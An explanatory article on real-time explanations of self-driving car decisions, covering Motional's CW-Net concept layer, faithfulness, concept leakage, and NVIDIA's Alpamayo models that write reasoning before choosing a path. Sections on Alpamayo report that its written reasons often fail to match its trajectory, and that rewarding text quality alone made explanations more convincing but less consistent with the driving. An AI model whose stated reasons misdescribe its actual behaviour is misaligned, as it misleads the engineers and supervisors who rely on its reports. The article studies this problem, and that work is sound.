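# Real-time explanations of self-driving car decisions: how they are made, tested statistically, and used in debugging, safety approval and supervision

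## What it means for a self-driving car to explain a decision

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car, either with a person ready to take over or with nobody at the wheel. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, which learn from recorded driving instead of following rules written by engineers. When a network does something odd, its developers often cannot say why, so researchers have looked for ways to explain its decisions. Some methods analyse logs after a trip, while others run in the car and show a person aboard the reasons for a manoeuvre as it happens.

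A test by the robotaxi company Motional on a private track illustrates the difficulty. The car carried a researcher, a support engineer and a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and is trained to take over when needed. It repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone, but the car stopped in the same place after the team removed the cone. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) traces the stop to the software, which had registered a stopped vehicle where there was none. Nobody could have worked that out by looking through the windscreen. The clue came from CW-Net, an addition to the driving software that links its choices to named situations such as "Approaching stopped vehicle".

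### The parts of the driving software

Explaining why a self-driving car stopped partly means identifying which piece of software stopped it. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), divides the usual design into perception, planning and control. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of which objects are present, where they are and how they are moving. The planner uses that description to choose a trajectory, which is a set of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. The controller makes the car follow it.

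Many cars also carry a safety layer that does not rely on the planner's choice. Motional's test car had a backup that braked when a collision was imminent. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that checks the trajectories the robotaxi's learned model produces. A sudden stop can therefore start in perception, the planner or the backup, and all three feel the same from the driver's seat.

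On each cycle, the planner in Motional's test car generated 146 candidate trajectories, 143 from a conventional generator and three from a network that predicts how traffic will move. A neural network then scored each candidate by how closely it resembled what a human driver would do, and the car followed the highest-scoring one. The scoring network had learned from 80 hours of expert driving.

If a planner is made of rules, an engineer investigating a needless stop can look for the rule that fired (such as braking if an object is within so many metres of the path) and check what triggered it. A scoring network has no such rule. It represents each candidate as a long list of unlabelled numbers, which it computes from the whole scene at once using typically millions of parameters. People call such a planner a black box because an engineer can print out every parameter and follow every multiplication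 and still not learn whether the cone mattered.

Some developers merge the modules into "end-to-end" networks, which take in raw sensor data and output steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building them. Kuznietsov and colleagues consider these networks much harder to interpret, because an engineer can no longer trace an error to one module. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates, a view that also favours Waymo because of its long head start.

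*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), a Motional engineer's account of the same tests, describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so it should not be taken to represent the cars Motional runs today. Those gaps are part of why the planner produced so much behavior worth explaining.

### Who needs the explanation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives anywhere without help). Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) summarise the levels in between in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed to help the driver. At Level 3 it does most of the driving, and at Level 4 it does all of it inside a fixed area. The difference that matters for explanations is who has to act on them.

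In a partly automated car, the person a live explanation would warn is an ordinary owner. At Level 3 the owner may be doing something else, but has to be ready to take over if the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. In a test car that person is a safety driver, who expects failures and may have an engineer in the next seat. In a driverless taxi there is nobody to warn. Motional's cars joined the Uber app in Las Vegas in March 2026 with a person at the wheel, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reports that they now carry Uber customers without one. Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Kenny and colleagues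 consider watching their display's explanations live suitable for driver-assistance systems, but for fully autonomous cars they propose using the explanations for debugging.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people who need explanations into end-users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. It also distinguishes questions about why the car did something, why it did not do something else, and what it would do if things were different. Each group relies on these questions differently.

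An engineer debugging a self-driving car asks why it made a decision, and then what it would have done if something had been different. If the car stopped near a traffic cone, for example, the engineer may ask whether it would still have stopped without the cone. The explanation can be long and technical, but it has to point to something the engineer can fix.

A safety assessor (a regulator, an auditor, an accident investigator) cares less about one stop than about whether the car's reasons hold up over many trips, or what the car detected before a crash. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem" of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency: an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no eyewitnesses. Investigators then have few clues beyond whatever the car recorded about its observations and the road rules it acted on.

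The person supervising the car wants to know what it will do next and whether to intervene. An explanation that would satisfy the engineer is useless to the supervisor if it takes a minute to read. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) concludes that there is no easily reusable definition of an "explainable" autonomous system, so designers have to ask each group what it needs.

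### Accurate, faithful and useful

Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as information that someone can understand and that serves as a reason, or part of one, for an outcome, but they don't require the reason to be the real one.

A concept-based explanation is a short list of named driving situations, or concepts, such as "Close to cyclist", each with a probability. A written explanation is a sentence or a paragraph, usually generated by a vision-language-action model. This type of network takes in camera images and text and outputs driving actions, often with written reasoning.

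Explanations also differ in how they connect to the decision. An explanation is post-hoc if the software produces it alongside or after the decision, so that deleting it would not change the driving. Concept readings can be post-hoc, or engineers can build the planner to score trajectories from those readings alone, as in CW-Net's main design. Written reasoning often comes before the trajectory and feeds into it, but may still have little influence on it.

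An explanation can be accurate, faithful or useful, and each property needs a separate test. It is accurate if it describes the road situation correctly. It is faithful if it identifies what caused the system's decision, even when the system was wrong about the road. It is useful if it measurably improves a person's predictions, decisions or repairs.

An accurate statement can still misidentify the cause of a decision and fail to help predict the next one. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a test of causal reasoning in driving models, gives the hypothetical example of a car approaching a green light with a pedestrian by the crosswalk and a parked car on the right shoulder. The car proceeds because of the light. The pedestrian would matter only if they stepped out, and the parked car is irrelevant. An explanation that gave the parked car as the reason would be right that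 it was there, but wrong about the cause and no help in predicting the moving car's next action.

Real models show a milder form of this. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited camera images to erase the objects that models had given as reasons. The models' new written reasoning no longer mentioned those objects, but the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In 155 ordinary scenes, the model Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right. Its path ended on the stated side in 71 of them, slightly worse than chance.

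In the cone incident, by contrast, the explanation was faithful but false. The reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car braked, and the planner's scores depended on that reading, but the road ahead was clear. The explanation was still useful to the team, who could test it and predict the next stop. The same reading on a screen in the back of a driverless taxi would give a passenger nothing to decide or repair. Even people whose task is to follow what the car is doing may gain little from explanations when it behaves as expected. In an online study by Kenny and colleagues, CW-Net's explanations brought no significant improvement in that situation.

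An explanation can also be useful when it neither describes the road correctly nor explains what the car did. In further track tests, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, yet the reading for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. That was plainly wrong about the road, and it did not explain the stop either. The planner had no input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one; the backup brake stopped the car. But the driver noticed the reading and began to engage self-driving from lower speeds, which was the right response. An explanation can be faithful only to the component it comes from, so the low reading reflected the planner well enough but not the backup brake.

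A fourth case is harder to classify. The car kept getting stuck just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver suspected that the zone was the cause. The concept reading indicated parked cars close by, so the driver steered away from them by hand, and the car set off again. This concept's readings came from a post-hoc version of CW-Net, and the planner never used them. The explanation was useful and, as far as one test can show, correct about the cause, but the design did not guarantee that it would be correct.

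People in the field use these words loosely, sometimes when describing the same system. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* credits CW-Net with "accurate, understandable explanations". The research paper claims that the explanations are faithful, and the accuracy figures it reports are modest. Plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds to a reader, can also be mistaken for faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain themselves, describes these explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful.

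### What "real time" demands

An explanation that appears while the car drives has to be ready within one planning cycle. The planner keeps choosing new trajectories as the scene changes, so a slower explanation describes a choice the car has already replaced. If the model writes its reasoning before it produces a path, every extra word also delays the path. The car's hardware also limits which models can run. Waymo's largest models are too big for real-time decisions on the vehicle, so the company trains smaller ones to imitate them. An explanation that only the large model could produce would come too late, and it would describe a different network from the one that drove.

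The second deadline is the time a person has to read the explanation and act on it. Most adults need nearly three seconds to read a typical piece of model reasoning such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and at 50 kilometres per hour the car covers about 40 metres in that time. CW-Net's dashboard showed percentages instead, which a driver can read at a glance but has to interpret more. Even so, the driver in the cyclist tests became aware of the low reading over repeated runs, not in a single approach. In the online study, participants watched video clips and then answered questions on a blacked-out screen, with no car to take over. Both results concern what people learn about a car from its explanations, not whether someone can read one and act on it within the same emergency.

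### Terms for reading the test results

Kenny and colleagues measured how well CW-Net's concept readings detect the situations they are meant to catch. Averaged across concepts, the readings caught 77% of real cases (their recall), but only 23% of their alarms were right (their precision).

Studies with people compare groups, such as one that sees explanations and one that sees only speed and steering data. The effect size is the size of the difference between the groups. Cohen's d, a common measure, expresses it in standard deviations, the typical spread of individual scores; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. When the test car did something surprising, people who saw explanations better predicted what it would do under changed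 conditions (d = 0.606, 95% confidence interval 0.203 to 1.009). The best estimate is a medium effect, but the data are also consistent with a small or large one.

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and they set a stricter threshold when they run many tests, because some will pass by chance. A p-value depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, so an effect that is not significant is not necessarily small. In the same study, the difference in how well people understood the car's behaviour during unsurprising events was −0.514. This is a medium-sized difference, and its negative sign suggests that people who saw explanations scored lower. Its p-value did not meet the stricter threshold, and a study with 99 participants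 could not determine whether the difference was real.

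## Building concepts into the planner

In Motional's test car, one network at the end of the planner produced the score that determined where the car went. Kenny and colleagues replaced that network with two new ones and left the rest of the planner unchanged. Their argument that CW-Net's explanations are faithful depends on what those two networks receive and pass on.

### From scene to score

The planner starts from s, a description of the objects that perception has found on the road. A scene encoder, H, turns s into h, a long list of numbers that summarises the scene. A trajectory generator, G, proposes the 146 candidate paths, τ₁ to τ₁₄₆, most of them smooth paths to set points along the planned route. A scene-trajectory encoder, E, combines h with each candidate to produce zᵢ, a list of numbers that represents path i in this scene.

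In the original planner a final network, R, turned each zᵢ into a single score:

rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

The researchers call this score a reward. The unnamed numbers in zᵢ are what make this planner a black box.

CW-Net has no R. A concept classifier, C, turns zᵢ into one value for each concept, and a new scorer, R′, turns those few values into the reward:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The car follows the candidate with the highest r′ᵢ. R′ receives only the concept values, so information in zᵢ that C does not pass on cannot affect the choice.

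C's raw outputs are logits, which can be far above or below zero. A standard formula converts them to probabilities: a logit of 0 becomes 50%, and a logit of 3 about 95%. C computes a set of values for every candidate, but the dashboard shows only those for the chosen candidate. The car must compute these values for R′ before it can choose a path, so displaying them adds almost no delay.

### An example with two paths and three concepts

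Suppose the planner has only two candidates, carrying on and stopping, and three concepts. A weighted sum replaces the network R′, with weights of +3 for "Approaching stopped vehicle", −1 for "Slow" and +1 for "Intersection". All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle (+3) | Slow (−1) | Intersection (+1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10% | 10% | 60% | 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8 |
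| Stop, at first | 20% | 90% | 60% | 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Stop, a moment later | 80% | 90% | 60% | 2.4 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.1 |

At first the car carries on, because carrying on scores 0.8 and stopping scores 0.3. Then something in the scene raises the "Approaching stopped vehicle" value for the stopping path from 20% to 80%. Every other value stays the same, but stopping now scores 2.1, so the planner chooses it. The planner switches to stopping when the value passes about 37%.

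The dashboard would now show 80%, 90% and 60%. The highest figure belongs to "Slow", which counted against stopping. "Intersection" added 0.6 to both candidates, so it made no difference. The 80% for "Approaching stopped vehicle" decided the choice, but the driver can't tell this from the display, which omits the weights and the losing candidate. If that value had risen to 80% for both paths, carrying on would have scored 2.9 and won, and the driver would have read "Approaching stopped vehicle: 80%" in a car that did not slow down.

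Tomov writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it", and that the car can report which one. That claim is too strong for this display, and it is wrong for stops caused by the backup brake, as in the cyclist tests. A better display could list how much each concept favoured the winner over the runner-up, which here would be +2.1 for the stopped vehicle, −0.8 for "Slow" and 0 for "Intersection". The real R′ is a network, so the effects of its concepts do not simply add up, but an engineer could get a rough version of this list by changing one concept value at a time and rerunning R′.

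### Training on labels and on the old planner's choices

Kenny and colleagues trained only C and R′ and kept H, G and E fixed. To do this, they needed the original planner's training data and concept labels for it.

They used two datasets. The first has 500,000 scenarios and eight concepts: turning left, turning right, going straight, being stopped, moving slowly, approaching a stopped vehicle, being at an intersection, and being within three metres of another vehicle. The second has 3 million scenarios and ten concepts. Three describe the car's speed (stationary, 1 to 2 metres per second, and anything faster), and the other seven are following another vehicle, being at an intersection, being in a pick-up zone, and being close to a stop sign, traffic light, pedestrian or cyclist. The model in the cone incident was trained on the first dataset, and the model in the cyclist tests was trained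 on the second.

Each scenario has 146 candidates, which gives C 73 million training examples in the first dataset and 438 million in the second. In their 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues counted 141 candidates per scenario, which gives 70.5 million and 423 million examples. MIT News reported 130 million, which matches neither version.

Training reduced the average of two errors:

L_total = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

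The concept error measures how far C's values are from the labels. The researchers used cross-entropy for groups in which only one label can be true, such as left, right and straight. It penalises the network for giving the true option a low probability. They used binary cross-entropy, which treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question, for the other concepts in the first dataset and all the concepts in the second. Because some situations are much rarer than others, they also applied a focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network still gets wrong.

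The trajectory error is also a cross-entropy. It compares CW-Net's choice with the candidate trajectory that the original planner chose, even where a human driver did something else. CW-Net therefore learned to copy the planner's mistakes along with its good decisions. This suits its purpose, because a wrapper that corrected the needless stops would have hidden the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain.

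### What the wrapper costs, and which planner it explains

Kenny and colleagues used nuPlan, a public benchmark of recorded traffic with a simulator, to measure the effect on driving. They ran the simulator in closed loop, so each choice the simulated car made affected the situation it met next.

The original planner did well when it followed a lane or slowed from high speed. It covered more than 93% of the distance a human driver covered, avoided collisions in more than 90% of runs, and was less than a metre from the human's position after five seconds. From a standing start, it covered 74% of the distance and avoided collisions in only 81% of runs. With CW-Net added, every measure stayed within 1% of the original, so the planner still collided in about a fifth of its standing starts.

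According to the preprint, CW-Net picked the same candidate path as the original planner 94–95% of the time. The differences hardly affected the driving scores, perhaps because many candidates are nearly identical. We can't tell from a benchmark average whether the disagreements are concentrated in the unusual situations that people most want explained.

Even when the two planners agree, R bases its choice on everything in zᵢ, while R′ uses eight or ten values. The concept readings therefore explain the wrapped planner, which is the one a supervisor needs to understand if CW-Net is driving the car. They are weaker evidence about the original planner for an engineer who wants to repair it.

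Kenny and colleagues describe the false stopped-vehicle reading in the cone incident as causally faithful to the "underlying planner", but the architecture guarantees this only for the version that contains C and R′. An engineer who wanted to extend the finding to the original planner would have to replay the recorded scene through R and check that it also favors stopping. This would show only that the two planners behave alike. Because R has no unit for stopped vehicles, the engineer would still need to change the scene, or the numbers in zᵢ, to find out what R responded to.

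### The parallel variant

Kenny and colleagues also built a parallel version in which R determines the car's choice without input from C. C receives the same zᵢ and computes the same kind of concept values, but passes nothing to R. The dashboard looks the same. In the two-path example, raising "Approaching stopped vehicle" from 20% to 80% would change the display but not the car's choice.

This makes the readings post-hoc. Kenny and colleagues accept that such readings may be less faithful, but offer the variant because it is simpler to build. They also cite research on language models in which such explanations often worked well. The readings and the scores come from the same zᵢ, so they are likely to change together much of the time. However, C may use information in zᵢ that R does not use, or miss information that R depends on.

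The parallel variant's one advantage over the main design is that the original planner still drives the car. An engineer looking for faults in that planner might reasonably prefer this variant and test each of its suggestions on the road, as the driver did with its readings at the pick-up zone.

### What the guarantee covers

Kenny told MIT News that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". In the main design, the guarantee is that if the concept values of all the candidate paths stay the same, nothing else in the scene can change which path the planner chooses.

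This guarantee covers only the planner's arithmetic. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that networks of this type learn statistical associations from their training data, which may not match causes in the world. If recorded drivers usually slowed near intersections because of the traffic there, R′ could learn to favour slow paths at all intersections, even empty ones. The concept "intersection" would then be the true cause of the car's slowing, even though an empty intersection is a poor reason to slow.

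The guarantee also applies only from C onward. H and E remain opaque, so CW-Net can show that a high value for "Approaching stopped vehicle" led the car to stop beside the cone, but not what in the scene produced that value. It might have been a parked car, the shape of the kerb or a quirk of the map. Kenny and colleagues concede in the preprint that CW-Net cannot explain why it assigns a particular concept to a scene.

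CW-Net descends from the prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net, which Kenny, Tucker and Shah published in 2023. PW-Net explains an agent's decisions through examples that people have picked out and annotated. A person can judge whether the comparison with such an example is sensible, which a bare percentage does not allow. However, *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotating examples by hand is not feasible in every domain.

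### Concept values that carry more than their names

CW-Net also derives from the concept bottleneck model. *What's in the Bottle?*, a 2026 survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, describes these models as passing their predictions through intermediate concepts that people can ideally understand. A typical one, in the form Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates attributes such as black wings and medium size from a photograph of a bird, then predicts the species from those estimates. A person can correct a wrong estimate and see whether the predicted species changes.

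This works as an explanation only if the value for "black wings" carries information about black wings alone. Often it also carries other information, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, with tumour grade as one of its concepts. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the network has no concept for that. During training it can learn to encode signs of spread in the number for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also changes the hidden information, and the recommendation may shift for no medical reason.

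Parisini and colleagues define leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its predicted value contains more information about the final answer than its true value does, or if it contains too much information about other concepts.

A network can score well on tests even if its final stage relies on more than the concepts themselves. Parisini and colleagues compared two networks on a toy task, each of which got more than 99% of its concepts and about 99% of its final answers right. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should not reduce accuracy. The network that passed probabilities to its final stage lost no accuracy, but the one that passed logits fell about 30 percentage points below the accuracy that the true concepts allow, because its final stage relied on extra information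 in the logits.

In Kenny and colleagues' notation, R′ receives logits. A driver would see probabilities of 0.1% and 0.001% as the same near-zero reading, but their logits are about −6.9 and −11.5, and R′ can treat those very differently.

Kenny and colleagues report no measure of leakage, but their figures make it likely. In the second dataset, every speed above 2 metres per second (about 7 kilometres per hour) is labelled "Fast". The planner has to choose between paths at 20 and 50 kilometres per hour, and CW-Net makes the same choice as the original 94–95% of the time. The labels alone could hardly provide enough information for that, so at least one concept value almost certainly varies with speed in finer steps than its label does.

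The first dataset supports the same conclusion. Its three steering labels, two speed labels and three yes-or-no labels allow at most 48 combinations, too few to give each of the 146 candidates a different score. The paper also does not specify whether all the candidates in a scenario share one set of labels. If they do, a perfectly accurate C would give every candidate the same values, and R′ could not rank them.

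An incomplete list of concepts encourages leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts that a task needed, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 types of model they compared. Eight or ten concepts are very few for driving, and neither list includes the colour of a traffic light, the width of a gap or the car's position in its lane. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) notes that networks given concept bottlenecks after training still classify images less accurately than the originals. CW-Net's performance loss of under 1% is impressive by comparison, but one possible reason is that its concept values carry more information than their labels describe.

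*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Lists of concepts used in practice are nearly always incomplete, so a model that leaks nothing will often be inaccurate, and its concepts cannot fully explain its answers. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a person supplies the true concepts.

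The argument is persuasive for a case like speed. If the value for "Fast" rises with the car's speed, it doesn't mislead a driver who reads it. But if information about a cyclist leaked into the value for "Intersection", the dashboard could show a value near zero for the cyclist while the cyclist was causing the stop, and an engineer would look for the fault in the wrong place. The guarantee would hold because the concept values would still determine the choice, but the label on the display would be misleading.

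*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one way to check for this, which is to retrain a model on shuffled concept labels that carry no information about the input or the answer. If accuracy stays high, information is passing through the concept layer regardless of the labels. For CW-Net, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels, retrain C and R′, and see whether they still match the original planner about 94% of the time. If they did, the concept names would do little to constrain the choice.

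A low leakage score can be misleading, because a model can get one by bypassing its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four types of concept model, and the one with the lowest score, close to zero, predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. CW-Net's main design rules out this particular bypass.

### The researchers' replies on weak concepts

Kenny and colleagues do discuss a related problem. They added C to a planner that had never learned these concepts, so zᵢ may not separate them, in which case C cannot detect them reliably. They saw this in their prototype, where C detected most real cases of concepts such as "Close to another vehicle" and "Close to pedestrian" but also raised many false alarms.

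They first reply that better-trained networks learn to separate many concepts on their own, so companies with more advanced planners are unlikely to have the problem. Most of the research they cite for this concerns language models. It is reasonable to expect the same for driving, but they tested only one planner.

They also argue that a badly detected concept can be informative. If C cannot distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, perhaps the planner cannot either, which might explain why it fails to stop. The cyclist tests support this argument. The reading was near zero because the planner had no input for cyclists.

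However, a low reading can also mean that C is poor at extracting information that zᵢ does contain, for instance because C had too few examples of a rare concept. In the main design, R′ would still lack the information, so the reading would correctly indicate a gap in the wrapped planner, but the original planner might not have that gap. The researchers could not tell from the reading alone which explanation was right. They found out by examining how the planner was configured.

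### Other driving models built around concepts

Kenny and colleagues did not compare CW-Net with another method. They knew of no other method that made this type of planner (one that learns from human driving how to score paths) interpretable by design, although concept layers do exist for other kinds of driving model.

In *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (2024), Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues trained a model that describes driving scenes through a layer of concepts and predicts control commands from that layer. One use they propose is to work out whether a driver changed the gap to the car ahead because of something on the road or because of a change in preference. They report performance competitive with a model that uses unnamed visual features.

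Peng's master's thesis, *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models* (2025), comes closer to CW-Net by adding concept layers to an already trained driving model. To reduce the labelling work, Peng used vision models to find and outline objects in each frame, and software to combine the results into concept labels. A developer can therefore change the list of concepts without relabelling the data by hand. The modified model was about as accurate as the original, or better.

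*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) uses no labels. It takes end-to-end models that score candidate paths and adds a sparse autoencoder just before the scorer, where CW-Net has its concept classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a dense list of numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognisable thing. To name an entry, the researchers look at the scenes in which it is most active or matters most to the model's output.

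They then replaced individual entries with their average values and reran the scorer to see how much the scores depended on each one. Suppressing entries linked to bad decisions made the models better at avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights, without retraining.

CW-Net's developers choose its concepts in advance, so a driver sees a short list of familiar terms, but a problem that nobody thought to label won't have its own term on the list. A sparse autoencoder can reveal such a problem, though someone still has to work out what each feature it finds means, and may get it wrong. Kenny and colleagues suggest finding concepts without labels as a next step for CW-Net. They also expect their method to work in end-to-end systems, some of which already have a suitable place for it. For example, the camera-based planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for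 End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), like CW-Net, proposes several paths and scores each one.

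## Producing explanations in words, images and rules

A concept layer can report only the situations its developers thought to label, while a written explanation can also describe others, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving the car through. Other methods highlight parts of the camera image or trace a decision through logged data and written rules.

### From commentary to driving models that write

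BDD-X, released in 2018, was an early dataset of driving explanations. Annotators watched recorded drives and wrote down what the car was doing and why. The researchers then trained a network to write similar sentences. They tried to make its writing part attend to the same image regions as its driving part, because they recognised that a fluent sentence might have nothing to do with the steering.

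In 2023 the London company Wayve released LINGO-1, a model that commented on a drive and answered questions about it but did not control the car. LINGO-2, released a year later, produced both words and a path for the car. Wayve also published LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes that other developers now use to test their models.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by the chipmaker NVIDIA, is one of the most detailed published accounts of how such a model works. The company has since renamed the model Alpamayo 1 and released two larger or better-trained successors, according to its fact sheet *LLM Info* (August 2026).

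### How Alpamayo produces a sentence and a path

In the published experiments, the model receives images from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and a record of the car's recent motion. A vision encoder turns each image into about 160 tokens, the units a language model processes. The language model then writes a short explanation one token at a time, each based on everything before it. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* includes one that begins "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones".

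A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory. It starts from random numbers and corrects them in steps:

a₍ₜ₊δ₎ = aₜ + δ · v(aₜ, o, Reason)

Here a is a list of 64 pairs of numbers, each giving an acceleration and a curvature. The symbol o stands for the camera images and past motion, Reason is the text, and v is the correction the network computes. With δ = 0.2, the computation takes five steps. A simple model of vehicle motion converts the result into 64 positions a tenth of a second apart, forming a 6.4-second path.

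The text can change the path because v receives it. But v also receives o, which contains all the image information, so v could learn to ignore the text. CW-Net's scorer receives only the concept values, so it has no other input. Alpamayo would still work as a planner without the text, and NVIDIA trained such a version as its baseline.

The version that writes does drive somewhat better. On difficult recorded scenes, NVIDIA had each model propose six paths and measured how far the best one was, on average, from the human driver's. The distance was 0.868 metres with written reasoning and 0.994 without, a 12% improvement. In 75 hard simulated scenarios, the writing model left the drivable area in 11% of runs and the baseline in 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. (The fact sheet misreports this result, attributing the 35% fall in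 off-road driving to close encounters.)

These gains don't show that a particular sentence affected a particular path. Training on explanations may have taught the network to pick out the relevant objects, which would improve its driving regardless of what it wrote at the time.

### Where the training explanations come from

NVIDIA found three faults in earlier collections of driving explanations. Some explanations were too vague to imply any action, such as advice to be cautious. Others cited irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather. Still others explained a decision by something that happened after it, because the annotators had seen the whole clip.

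The company designed its own dataset, Chain of Causation, to avoid these faults. When the car suddenly changes its behaviour, the labelling centres on a moment about half a second before it reacts. An annotator first looks only at the two seconds before that moment and marks whatever might matter, such as a pedestrian or a lane closure. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks at most one speed decision from a list of seven and at most one steering decision from a list of eight, and writes an explanation using the factors already marked, plus the route or traffic rules where they apply.

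A second annotator checks the result against a list of rules. One rule is to prefer the immediate cause, so if a car stops third in the queue at a red light, the explanation should name the stopped car ahead rather than the light.

Human-verified labels make up about a tenth of the data. Large vision-language models such as GPT-5 produced the rest from the video, the car's path and an automatically generated list of its movements. To check these labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers matched those of human evaluators 92% of the time. GPT-5 was therefore checking some of its own labels, though its agreement with the human evaluators makes this less worrying.

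A more basic limitation is that nobody asked the drivers in the recordings why they acted as they did. The annotator sees a driver slow down with a pedestrian near the kerb, and infers that the pedestrian was the reason. A model trained on such labels learns to write what an observer would say about a competent driver. That should make its sentences sensible, but nothing at this stage of training makes them describe the model's own computation. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that, as a result, the model may cite causes that are not in the scene and its text may contradict its path.

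More of this labelling is now automatic. NVIDIA trained its largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, on about 3.7 million explanations, and the model can write new ones for other developers' recordings. A carmaker that uses these labels will train its model on one network's guesses about why a human driver braked. In a technical post, NVIDIA reports that one of its own models scored the labels on 8,000 clips for similarity to expert annotations. They received 0.652, against 0.450 for a general-purpose model of about the same size.

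### Rewarding agreement between text and path

NVIDIA tried to fix the contradictions with reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces several pairs of text and path, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated pairs more likely.

For one part of the score, a large reasoning model compares the text with the reference explanation and awards 0 to 5 points. Another part checks whether the text matches the path. Software converts the path into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended movement from the text, and compares the two. The pair earns 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either differs or the software cannot interpret the text. A third part rewards safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's.

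NVIDIA added these rewards in stages to a small version of the model, with these results:

| Training | Grade for text (0–5) | Share of texts that match the path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reward for text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for text and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With rewards for text, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

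The second row shows that when NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the text, the explanations improved by almost half but matched the car's path less often. A developer who judged the model by reading its explanations would have preferred this version, even though they were a less reliable guide to its driving.

The consistency reward corrected this, but it checks the explanation only against what the car does. Suppose the model writes that it is slowing for a cyclist, and the path slows. The model gets the full reward even if the network slowed because of a traffic light and would have ignored the cyclist.

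The figures also come from the same scoring methods that the training rewarded, so they probably make the result look better than it is. Manalu and colleagues tested a later model, Alpamayo-1.5, which NVIDIA had also trained with reinforcement learning. In less than half of cases, the model's path ended on the side stated in its text. The two tests define agreement differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on 0.85 as a general estimate.

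### How long a sentence takes

On a workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to go from camera images to a trajectory, just under the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA gives as the usual limit. Generating 40 tokens of text took 70 of those milliseconds, and without the text the model needed 29. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels about a metre in 70 milliseconds.

This is partly why the system has an action expert. If the language model also wrote out the path token by token, the total time would rise to 312 milliseconds.

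A car's computer is less powerful than a workstation and also has to run other software. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model for the company's in-car computer that has 2 billion parameters, compared with 34 billion for Alpamayo 2 Super. According to the post's AI-generated summary, Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from image to trajectory.

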